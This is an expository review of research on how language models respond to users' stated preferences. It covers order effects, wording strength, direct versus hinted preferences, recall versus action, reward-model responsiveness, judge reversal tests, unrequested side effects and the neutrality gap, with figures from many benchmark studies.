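The order of the questions affects the answers. When the question about worked examples (B) comes first, 75 people want them, but only 60 do when the question about short answers (A) comes first. The number who want short answers is 50 when A comes first and 55 when it comes second. The equality still holds, because the number of people who give the same answer to both questions is 70 in both columns (40 yes to both plus 30 no to both in the first, and 50 plus 20 in the second). If 30 people in the second column had said no to both and 20 had given mixed answers, the total would have been 80 and the equality would have failed.

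Real surveys come close to this pattern. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites earlier research that found it in 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about Al Gore first. The share who called Gore honest was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second. But the share who rated the two men differently was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent.

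The equality comes from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, but ordinary processes can produce it too. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first, then

probability of different answers = (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

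Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds in both orders. The answers to B still shift, from b when B comes first to b + r(a − b) when it comes second. This account doesn't fit the human data in other respects, but it shows that satisfying the equality isn't evidence of a quantum effect.

Kang's July 2026 audit applied the test to one small model, Qwen3-4B, using 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, Kang recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and recorded the probability of each answer to the second question. The model broke the equality by more than the two percentage points Kang allowed on 13 pairs.

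Those failures are hard to interpret because the answers were saturated, meaning the model was almost certain of them. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99 percent at more than half of the points measured. A survey result of 60 percent yes reflects disagreement among people, but a model that is nearly certain of both answers will give matching answers either almost always or almost never. One changed answer can therefore turn a perfect pass into a total failure.

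A model can also pass the test even when question order changes its answers. On one pair, the model always said no to both questions in one order, but in the other it said yes to both 39 percent of the time. Its two answers matched every time, so it satisfied the equality despite a shift of 39 points on each question. Swapping the answer labels A and B, an irrelevant detail, also changed the verdict on four of the thirteen pairs that used them. Kang recommends checking for saturation before interpreting the result.

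### When order is information

The order of a list can convey meaning, so a model may not always be right to ignore it. Survey researchers allow for this. Pew Research Center shuffles many lists of answer options but generally doesn't shuffle scales such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor", because their order helps people answer. It sometimes reverses these scales instead.

A reader could fairly assume that someone who asks for "a cheap, direct flight" cares most about price. The user may have meant that, or may have mentioned price first because it came to mind first. If the list came from a form, the form's order may have influenced it.

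Later items can also deserve more weight, since the user may have changed their mind. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, added contradictory constraints to the end of 100 detailed instructions. One instruction asked for an email of exactly five sentences and then for at least ten. Models were more likely to follow the later constraint. They may have guessed that the user had changed their mind, or they may be biased towards recent text. The contradiction always came last, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

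A user can say whether the order of their preferences matters. If a request for a flight reads "in no particular order: cheap, direct", swapping the two words shouldn't change which flight the model chooses. If it reads "my priorities are 1. direct, 2. cheap", the model should follow the numbers and choose the same flight even if item 2 is written before item 1. If the user doesn't say what the order means, a model can reasonably guess either that the first preference matters more or that both matter equally.

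No published experiment seems to have compared these three versions of a user's preferences. The nearest evidence on a disclaimer comes from Xu and colleagues, who told their judges to ignore the order of the score options. The instruction left the order bias at 99 percent of its original strength, while adding two worked reference points reduced it by about a third. Score options aren't preferences, but the result gives reason to doubt that "in no particular order" would be enough.

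In one design, *MCJudgeBench* (2026) reverses a list of constraints but keeps each constraint's original number, so the list runs 3, 2, 1. The numbers there are only labels, but reversing a ranked list in the same way would show whether a model follows each item's rank or its position in the list.

A model may also resolve a conflict between preferences for reasons unrelated to their order. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models on constraints that could not all be met together, and all of them tended to keep prohibitions at the expense of requirements. If a user writes "direct if possible, and don't spend more than $300", the price limit may get more weight from the wording than from its place in the sentence.

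### Counterbalancing

To remove the effect of order, researchers usually counterbalance, which means using every order equally often so that order effects cancel in the average. Suppose a model books the direct flight 75 percent of the time when "direct" comes first and 45 percent when "cheap" comes first. Using each order for half of the requests gives an average of 60 percent. *Control Illusion* (2025) uses this method to find out which of two conflicting constraints a model tends to follow when both appear in the same message. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the answer scale for half of its samples.

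Long lists have too many orders to use them all. Seven preferences can appear in 5,040 orders, but repeatedly moving the first item to the end produces seven orders in which each item occupies each position once. These rotations balance position but not context, because most items keep the same neighbour in front of them. Xu and colleagues also used the reverse of each rotation, which gave ten orders for five score options.

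Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and a few orders were enough. Averaging over three balanced orders produced 70 percent of the improvement in agreement with human scores that averaging over ten did, and five produced 87 percent. Repeating the same order ten times produced only 8 percent, but the judges ran at temperature zero, so they gave nearly the same scores each time.

Counterbalancing corrects the average across orders, but the order a user writes can still affect the answer that user gets. In the flight example, users who wrote "direct" first get a direct flight 75 percent of the time and the others 45 percent, so the average of 60 percent describes neither group. If the users meant the order as a ranking, the average also mixes two different requests. In a similar case from Kang's audit, the departure from the equality was −0.56 with one set of answer labels and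 +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 was far from both.

A judge can average several scores, but an assistant booking a flight has to choose one. It could run the request with the preferences in both orders and check whether it chooses the same flight. If it doesn't, the user is the best person to say which preference matters more. Models don't reliably ask, even when the conflict is plain. In He and colleagues' tests of contradictory instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most likely to point out the problem, but it asked for clarification in only 36 percent of cases.

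## How strongly and how directly a preference is stated

One person ordering food through an assistant might write "I'd rather avoid nuts", and another might write "never give me nuts". The first would probably accept a good dish with a few almonds on top, and the second would not. A model should treat paraphrases of the same preference alike, but it should treat these two requests as differently as their strength warrants.

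People also vary in how directly they reveal a preference. Someone might write "I'm allergic to nuts", or might ask for help with an email that mentions a trip to hospital after a slice of pecan pie. The email only hints at the same strong preference, so the model has to infer it and may reasonably check with the user, but it should end up acting the same way in both cases.

### A response in proportion

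Strength matters when following a preference has a downside for the user, such as the extra price of a nut-free dish. Let q(s, c) be the probability that a model follows a preference of strength s when the downside has size c. In a graded response, q rises with s and falls with c, so as the downside grows, the model drops weak preferences first and follows the strongest ones almost regardless of its size.

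A model fails this standard if it ignores how strongly a preference is stated, for example by paying $10 extra to avoid nuts for both users. It also fails if its compliance drops sharply at one particular word, so that it treats slightly stronger wordings as commands and ignores slightly weaker ones.

A sudden drop in compliance isn't always a fault, however. Suppose a model will spend up to $3 extra to follow "I'd rather avoid nuts", up to $8 to follow "please avoid nuts", and any amount to follow "never give me nuts". If the nut-free dish costs $5 more, the model always follows the last two statements and never follows the first, which looks like a sudden drop. If the dish costs $2 more, it follows all three, and at $10 more it follows only the last. Across the three prices, it follows the first statement once, the second twice and the third three times, which is a graded response. A tester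 therefore has to vary the cost as well as the wording.

Ignoring how strongly a preference is stated can also be prudent. Serving nuts to someone with an allergy is far worse than leaving out a dish they would have liked, so an assistant might treat even a mild remark about nuts as a ban, though the same caution would make little sense for coriander.

MAESTRO's prompts give strength as a percentage, but most people use words, and models can fail to distinguish between similar ones. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turned ten intensity words into a numerical allocation. With the temperature at zero and no other context, the ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50 in all 30 runs, while "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 0.70.

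The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.845, where 1 is a perfect match. Ties alone would have left the correlation above 0.9, so some words also came out in the wrong order. The ties are more understandable than the ordering errors, because many people would struggle to say whether "marginally" is weaker than "slightly".

### From "requires" to "encourages"

The most detailed evidence on strength of wording concerns rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five toner suppliers. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. A note from the legal department described a state regulation on purchases over $1,000.

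The researchers changed the verb in the note, so that the state required, expected, recommended or encouraged the use of certified suppliers. A plain-information version reported only that the regulation existed and that the legal department wanted staff to know about it. The table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier when the note mentioned no penalty, along with the average for all twelve.

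| Model | Requires | Expects | Recommends | Encourages | Plain information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 84% | 64% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 95% | 84% | 50% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 78% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 96% | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% | 60% |
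| Average of all twelve | 98% | 93% | 67% | 59% | 70% |

GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified supplier every time, whatever the verb. That is a perfect score in a test of legal compliance, but it means the model did not adjust to the strength of the wording. It had the company pay $2,400 extra even when the state merely encouraged it to. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Nemotron 3 Super came closest to varying their choices with the strength of the four verbs.

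Grok 4.1 Fast always chose a certified supplier under "expects" but almost never under "recommends". The drop also depended on the stakes. When the note added that an audit was likely and could bring a $7,200 fine, Grok chose a certified supplier every time under "recommends" too. It seems to treat a recommendation as optional, which is reasonable, and then weigh the costs.

The paper's main text also describes a collapse in DeepSeek V3.2, but its tables show a smaller fall, from 96 to 78 percent. Each wording had at most 25 runs, so chance could account for much of that fall.

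When a note only announced a regulation, Grok complied 60 percent of the time, far more often than when the note used "recommends". People usually have to obey regulations, and a plain announcement leaves that assumption in place, while "recommends" implies that compliance is optional. Preferences can work the same way. "I have a nut allergy" is not a request, but it should carry more weight than "I'd prefer no nuts".

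These verbs expressed a state's rule, which competed with the company's wish to save money, so the percentages may not apply to a user's own preferences. Still, if someone writes "I'd recommend keeping answers short" to be polite, a model may treat brevity as optional.

People can also state a preference more strongly by sounding more confident. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how far a user's opposing opinion moves a model's moral judgments. The opinion moved nine models. In four of them, the effect didn't grow with the user's stated confidence, and only Claude Sonnet 5 showed a clear rise at each increase. The lack of growth may be a good thing, since a model arguably shouldn't change its moral judgment because someone sounds sure.

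The same paper shows why a test needs more than one sentence for each level of strength. Rewording a hedged objection without changing its strength shifted the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by 20 percentage points. A tester who had tried only one of those wordings could have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of strength.

### Four ways to present a default

Sometimes nobody stated the preference on file. A setup form might fill in "answer length: medium", and a user who never looked at the field would appear to have chosen it. The weight a model gives such a value may depend on the sentence that introduces it.

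*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with two games. In one, the model is one of four players and takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. In the other, it contributes between 0 and 30 tokens to a fund that pays out only if the group gives at least 60. The prompt pre-filled a number, such as "Your extraction this round: 18", and followed it with one of four sentences.

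The researchers read each answer's probability directly from the model, so they didn't have to estimate it from repeated random draws. For a pre-filled number d, they defined

pull = P(model answers d, with d pre-filled) − P(model answers d, with nothing pre-filled).

A pull of 0 means the default made no difference, and a pull of 1 means it took the model from never choosing d to always choosing it. The table gives the average pull across seven models and all the numbers tested.

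| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Taking from the pool | Giving to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want. | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another. | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer. | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number. | 0.70 | 0.32 |

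The pull was weakest in both games when the prompt told the model to select whatever number it preferred. Montero-Porras and colleagues attribute this to the permission to choose freely, but all four sentences allow the model to change the number, and the last one ends with almost the same invitation. Those two sentences differ more in how they introduce the number. Saying that a system "suggests" 18 recommends it, while a number "shown by default" may mean nothing. If the models responded to this difference, they moved in the right direction by giving more weight to the stronger suggestion.

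Some models' choices changed too sharply between sentences to count as a graded response. When 18 was pre-filled, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of at least 0.99 under three of the sentences and 0.00 under the free-choice sentence. Other models' choices barely changed. GPT-5.1 chose 26, which has no strategic merit in the pool game, with a probability of at least 0.92 under every sentence.

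Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but their figures support the weaker claim that the effect of a wording depends on the model. In the pool game, the average pull differed by at most 0.29 between sentences, while the pull of any one sentence varied across models and numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

### Direct statements and hints

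When a user states the same preference less directly, the model must do more work to find it. PrefEval, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that includes an example of a visitor to New Orleans who dislikes jazz, presents each of its 1,000 preference-query pairs in three forms. In the first, the user states the preference explicitly in one sentence. In the second, the assistant offers several options and the user reveals the preference by accepting or rejecting them. In the third, the user mentions the preference in a single sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

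The models had more trouble with both indirect forms than with a directly stated preference, even when reminded to consider the user's preferences. Claude and Llama models did worst when the preference was mentioned within a longer conversation, while Mistral models did worst when they had to infer it from the user's choices.

The distance between the preference and the question had an even larger effect. The researchers filled the gap with turns from unrelated real conversations. With explicit preferences and no reminder, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to below 30 percent within five turns, and it approached zero as the gap grew from 30 turns to 300. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier. On a different benchmark in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on 72 percent of explicit preferences from a history of about 27,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

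Distance still matters for later models. *Towards Natural Personalization* introduces RealPref, a benchmark built around 100 invented users. The paper compares two histories of the same length, about 142,000 tokens. In one of them, most of the irrelevant conversation was moved to the end, which put the preference further from the question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored significantly lower on that history, so distance lowered their scores even though the length stayed the same.

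RealPref also keeps the test questions fixed while the user expresses the preference in one of four ways:

1. a direct statement in a single turn
2. an explicit mention partway through a longer conversation
3. a hint, such as a rhetorical question, without words like "prefer"
4. experiences and feedback spread over several conversations

For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, direct statements worked significantly better than explicit mentions, and explicit mentions worked significantly better than either indirect type. The two indirect types didn't differ significantly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only significant difference was that direct statements worked better than the other types. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no significant differences. The test was strict because a difference had to be significant on all three of RealPref's ratings, one of which measures general helpfulness.

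Flat results like Qwen's may occur because the models use the preference too little for its form to matter. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. When the researchers retrieved relevant parts of the history and put them next to the question, Qwen did use the preferences, and directness made a difference. Its awareness of the preference averaged 4.5 out of 5 for direct statements and 3.7 for experiences spread over several conversations.

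The hints were clear enough for people. Human testers who saw only the relevant conversation picked the option that matched the user's preference 98 percent of the time for the third type and 96 percent for the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well on the same task, although some answers could be guessed, since the model scored 56 percent without seeing any conversation. Failure to understand the hints is therefore not the main reason it uses them poorly in open-ended answers.

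### Failing to notice and failing to act

When an assistant suggests a jazz club to someone who dislikes jazz, it may have lost the preference. It may instead be able to report the preference when asked but fail to apply it to this question, or it may mention the preference and recommend the club anyway. These failures need different remedies, and it is often hard to tell from the answer alone which one occurred. Ignoring a preference isn't always a failure, because a model should set aside preferences that don't apply.

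PrefEval counts an answer that contradicts the user's preference as an unaware failure if it doesn't acknowledge the preference, and as an inconsistency if it first acknowledges the preference correctly. Without a reminder, most failures were unaware failures. Reminders and other prompting methods reduced these but produced some inconsistencies and some answers that invented preferences the user had never expressed.

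The inconsistent answers are good evidence that the model noticed the preference but didn't act on it. The unaware ones are ambiguous, because a model can take a preference into account without mentioning it, or retrieve it and then not use it. RealPref's awareness score has the same weakness, since an answer that recommends the right hotel gets the lowest mark for awareness if it never mentions the preference.

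Reminders are more informative because a model that succeeds only when reminded must already have had access to the preference. At 300 turns, a reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview on restaurant questions from 14 to 98 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 9 to 5 percent. So o1-preview could still retrieve the preference, but Gemini probably couldn't, even though a reminder had helped it at ten turns.

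*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests recall and action separately for each of 1,000 preferences. For a pollen allergy, the Know prompt is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the Act prompt is a request for a spring picnic plan. Both prompts stay the same across three versions of the conversation history. In the explicit version, the user mentions getting hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, the user wants help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

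A language model judged the picnic plan against one that the same model had written without any history. To pass, the plan had to reflect the preference in a way that the other did not. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the two strongest of the 16 systems:

| How the user revealed the preference | Passed Know | Passed Act | Passed Act, among those that passed Know |
|---|---|---|---|
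| Explicit | 99.5% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Incidental | 56.1% | 37.6% | 47.1% |
| Inferential | 80.9% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

The model almost always recalled explicitly stated preferences, so when it failed, it was nearly always because it didn't act on them. With the other versions, it often failed to recall the preference, and it acted on the preferences it did recall less often than on explicit ones.

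Incidental mentions were harder to recall than inferential ones, although the inferential version never names the preference. Feng and colleagues suggest that a side detail in an unrelated task is easy to overlook, while a conversation about sneezing and blossoms stays on the subject. Some incidental versions may also contain too little evidence. In the excerpt printed for one pollen allergy, the user lingers indoors and takes a pipe outside only on cool evenings. That isn't enough to infer hay fever, but a model that didn't infer it would fail the Know test.

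Some answers probably pass the Act test by luck. According to the table, Gemini passed it for about 45 percent of the inferential preferences that it had failed to recall. A conversation about blossoms and watery eyes might lead the model to suggest an indoor picnic without identifying an allergy, and that would be a real influence. But any conversation history can change an answer, and some changes will suit the preference by chance. Testing the model on a history without the relevant conversation would have measured the pass rate due to chance, but the study has no such control.

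Most of the systems Feng and colleagues tested were especially bad at acting on health preferences, and they warn that this is a weakness of models in general. The two strongest systems, however, acted on a larger share of the health preferences they recalled than of the neutral ones, such as a fondness for quiet mornings with tea. Averaged over the three versions, the shares were 71 and 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 62 and 52 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash.

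A system that passes the Know test can produce the preference when asked, but it may not have had the preference available while planning the picnic. To find out where the process failed, the researchers took 722 cases in which Mem0, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, had passed Know and failed Act. They first put the original conversation directly into the prompt. If the model still failed, they replaced the conversation with a plain sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

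Providing the conversation alone fixed 31 percent of the failures, which means that in those cases the memory system hadn't retrieved the right material. Adding the plain sentence fixed another 53 percent. In the remaining 16 percent, the model was given the preference in plain words and still didn't act on it, which is the clearest evidence in any of these studies of a failure to act. That share was similar whether the user had originally stated the preference or only hinted at it.

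Feng and colleagues call the middle group failures of comprehension. This group made up 60 to 70 percent of the failures with hints, where the name fits, but also 35 percent of the failures with explicit statements, where it fits less well. A model that can use "This user has a pollen allergy" but not "every spring I get hay fever from pollen" has probably understood both. The plain sentence may work better because it stands alone and reads like something the model should take into account. This would also help explain why Mem0, which stores short facts extracted from conversations, raised the share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o mini acted on from 16 to 55 percent.

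## Whether the stated preference is what the model follows

A model that ignores preferences passes every invariance test. If it answers everyone in 200 words, its answers will stay the same length however the tester rewords "I prefer short answers." To find out whether the model follows the preference, the tester also has to change the preference itself, not just its wording.

### Stability and responsiveness

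Rewording a preference tests stability, and reversing it tests responsiveness. A model can pass either test and fail the other. The table gives invented average answer lengths, in words, for the four combinations of passing and failing.

| Model | "I prefer short answers" | "Keep it brief" | "I prefer long answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and responsive | 60 | 60 | 400 |
| Unstable but responsive | 60 | 180 | 400 |
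| Stable but unresponsive | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Unstable and unresponsive | 100 | 260 | 180 |

In the last row, answers to the two requests for brevity average 180 words, the same as answers to the request for length, so the content of the preference makes no difference. A tester who tried only the first and third statements would see the answers grow from 100 words to 180 and wrongly conclude that the model was following the preference. Testing several wordings of each preference guards against this mistake.

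In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured both properties in 24 reward models, some of them general language models acting as judges. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts, each best answered by one of those responses. When the task was to define armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal definition suited someone preparing legal documents, and a chatty one suited someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

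Pairwise accuracy is how often a model scored the suitable response above an unsuitable one. Consistency is how often it ranked all four responses in the same order for a prompt and both its paraphrases. A model that ignored the prompt would always produce the same ranking, so its consistency would be 100 percent. It could still be detected by its pairwise accuracy, which would be exactly 50 percent because each response is the suitable one for one of the four prompts.

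| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four responses at once | 58.2% | 1.6% |

The Skywork and Tulu models are about equally consistent, so a test that only reworded the prompts would rate them the same. But the Tulu model picks the response the user wants only slightly more often than chance. Qwen3-235B is as accurate as the Skywork model but far less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to being both inaccurate and inconsistent.

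Some of the inconsistency in the two Qwen models may have causes other than the wording. The researchers shuffled the four responses before a model ranked them all at once, so the order could also have affected the ranking. The prompts also describe a situation instead of naming a style, which makes the preference harder to identify than a plain statement such as "I prefer formal answers".

Yu and colleagues suggest that a reward model might not respond to a stated preference because of its training data. Developers usually train these models on people's choices between pairs of responses, without the reasons for the choices. The model learns one overall standard, which can include favoring longer responses, and applies it to everyone.

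### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether an LLM judge changes its verdict when a scoring criterion is reversed. They took criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. For 1,000 conversations, a small language model rewrote a criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether the same response met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8 percent of pairs when Gemma had written the response, and in 32.2 percent when Llama had.

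When the verdict didn't flip, it was usually because the judge ruled that the response failed both the criterion and its opposite, which happened in 82.4 percent of the Gemma pairs and 64.7 percent of the Llama pairs. Both rulings can be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the response to tell the patient to see a doctor within a day, and the reversed version requires it to tell the patient not to. A response that never mentions doctors meets neither. The judge ruled that the response met both, which would be a contradiction, in only 0.8 percent of the Gemma pairs and 3.1 percent of the Llama pairs.

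With a strict negation, such as "does not tell the patient to see a doctor within a day", exactly one of the two verdicts would have to be yes. Bagaria and colleagues don't separate strict negations from looser opposites, so the flip rates probably understate how responsive the judge was.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the criterion the same and changing the response. A language model wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it. In 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, the judge's verdict was yes only for the response meant to meet the criterion. In 17.8 percent, it was yes only for the response meant to violate it. Their counts work out to yes verdicts for 59 percent of the responses meant to meet the criterion and 40 percent of those meant to violate it. Either the judge was poor at applying criteria, or many of the responses did not meet or violate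 the criterion as intended.

Both results therefore apply more to one small, outdated judge than to LLM judges in general. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity doesn't explain their findings, but they didn't test a larger judge. The paper also lists a temperature of 1 for all model queries and reports no reruns, so some of the flips and non-flips could be noise.

They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 80 to 88 percent, depending on which model had written the responses being judged. Guessing would score 50 percent. Criteria containing words such as "not" and "fail" were more likely to get a no.

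This doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. A response is more likely to be polite than to name the correct starting dose of a drug, and a classifier can learn that from the criteria even if the judge is perfect. Bagaria and colleagues raised this objection and ran the reversal tests to address it. A more direct check would be to train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts and see whether those are harder to predict.

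"I prefer long answers" is also only a loose opposite of "I prefer short answers", because a medium answer satisfies neither. A tester can avoid this problem by counting words instead of passes and failures, to see whether the answers got longer and by how much.

### Changes nobody asked for

When a user asks for brevity, a model may give answers that are shorter but also curt. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), offers a way to measure the requested change and the side effect separately. It treats a text as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable traits, such as length and formality, each scaled from 0 to 1.

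Let z₀ be the original text, z* the point the user asked for, and ẑ the text the model produced. The steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split the error vector into a part along the requested direction, z* − z₀, and a part at right angles to it. They then define

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖,

orthogonality = (size of the error across it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

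Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the change the user wanted. Orthogonality measures how much of the change the model made was a side effect.

For example, a user asks a model to cut a text's length from 0.8 to 0.4 and says nothing about its formality, which is 0.5. The model returns a text with a length of 0.5 and a formality of 0.2. The error along the requested direction is 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The error perpendicular to it is 0.3 and the total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. The model made three-quarters of the requested cut, but it changed the formality as much as the length.

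Chang and colleagues had models rewrite 64 texts toward 32 goals each, using four traits: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each prompt asked for changes in some of these traits, such as making the text "slightly more formal". Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.46 in the 70-billion version. Side effects barely decreased with size. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best performers, still had a median orthogonality of 0.72, meaning that its texts typically changed about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested direction.

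Many side effects were changes in traits associated with the requested one. When prompted for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made the text more formal too. Its steering error was larger for requests to move the two traits in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal text (0.54), than for requests to move them in the same direction (0.40).

Whether the extra formality is a fault depends on what the user wants. The measure assumes that people want every trait they don't mention to stay the same, but someone who asks for a more difficult text may expect it to sound more formal. The result for opposite changes doesn't rely on this assumption, because those prompts specified how both traits should change.

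Adding "don't change anything else" and similar instructions didn't solve the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one helped more. The best of four attempts by the small Llama model had a lower steering error than a single attempt by any model, including GPT-4.1, so the small model could produce better rewrites but rarely did.

A model can also avoid side effects by leaving the text unchanged. In a simpler test with two traits, the small Llama model copied the original text word for word in 13 percent of cases, and each copy has an orthogonality of zero. When Chang and colleagues trained the model to minimize orthogonality alone, average orthogonality fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged. Training on the full steering error cut miscalibration to 0.29 and left orthogonality at 0.16.

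### Preferences that break correct answers

A wrong answer is a more serious side effect than a change in tone. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, introduce PERG, which adds preferences to multiple-choice questions about facts and common sense. A preference for concise explanations should change how the model explains its answer, but not which answer it picks. They define

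breakage rate = 1 − P(correct with the preference, given correct without it).

After Okite and colleagues added one relevant preference, about 5 percent of the previously correct answers from GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B became incorrect, as did 26 percent of those from Mistral 7B. They also found that most models failed to follow the preference 10 percent of the time or less, so the weaker models followed preferences more reliably than they kept their answers correct.

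The breakage rate is not adjusted for the noise floor. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time, whatever the preference. Of the questions it gets right on the first run, it will get 5 percent wrong on the second, giving a breakage rate of 5 percent even though the preference had no effect. The lowest rates in the study could therefore be mostly noise, but Mistral 7B's rate is harder to explain as noise.

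The harm also depended on the kind of preference. A request for conciseness could lead the model to leave out reasoning it needed for a complex question. On short questions about common misconceptions, requests for conciseness did the least harm, and requests for context or practical examples did more. When the researchers added irrelevant preferences to the list, such as ones about travel or shopping, the models followed the relevant one less often, but the breakage rate stayed about the same for most models.

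Okite and colleagues reduced both kinds of failure by splitting the task. One model call answers the question without seeing the preference, and another rewrites the answer to suit it. Among cases Llama 3 70B had previously answered correctly, the share with a wrong answer or an ignored preference fell from 9.0 to 6.5 percent. This should work for preferences about style, but if a preference affects the answer itself, as a nut allergy affects the choice of restaurant, the assistant would have to start again.

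### The neutrality gap

A user's traits can also affect choices they have nothing to do with. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models make choices for invented users. In one test, the models were told that the user either liked or avoided risk, and asked which of two phone cases the user would choose. The cases were identical except that one was vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. Models were more likely to choose tangerine for the risk-taker.

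If the prompt doesn't mention colour, that may be a reasonable guess. Ren and colleagues therefore added a statement about colour to some prompts. A directional statement gave the user a strong preference for vivid or muted colours, while a neutral one gave the user no consistent leaning. For a choice between two options, they measured

sensitivity = |P(vivid, for a risk-taker) − P(vivid, for a cautious user)|.

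The neutral statement only requires the model's probability of choosing each case to stay the same when the attitude to risk changes. That probability doesn't have to be one half.

Directional statements almost eliminated the problem across five open models and 477 test scenarios, some of which involved other pairs of traits. Sensitivity exceeded 0.15 in at most 3.6 percent of scenarios for any model when the statements were directional, compared with 38 to 76 percent when they were neutral. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A model can pass the directional test by picking the option the prompt names, so the neutral test is a better check on whether the model applies the risk trait only where it is relevant.

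In a separate set of 800 checks, there were 515 in which the model accurately reported that the user had no preference but still made a choice that shifted with the unrelated trait.

In another experiment, the models chose between two investment funds for a user with no colour preference. The prompt said the brochure colours were random. When the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, changing the user from cautious to risk-taking raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95 percentage points. When the safer fund had the vivid brochure, the increase was only 70 points. The gap came from three of the five models, and the other two barely reacted to the colours.

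Ren and colleagues traced the influence by blocking parts of the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. When they blocked attention to the risk description while the models compared the options, average sensitivity fell from 0.33 to 0.07, but the models also lost 97 percent of their response to the risk trait in decisions where it should have mattered.

Instructions worked better when they gave the model an alternative action. The researchers examined 18 cases in GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 where a risk-taking or frugal persona affected unrelated choices. They counted a case as contained if an instruction removed at least 70 percent of the unwanted influence and kept at least 60 percent of the intended effect.

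| Instruction | Cases contained, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| States where the trait applies and gives an ordinary default elsewhere | 14 |
| Gives an ordinary default only | 14 |
| Gives directions for the specific task | 12 |
| States where the trait applies only | 8 |
| Prohibits the influence only | 5 |
| Labels the question as not a risk decision | 4 |

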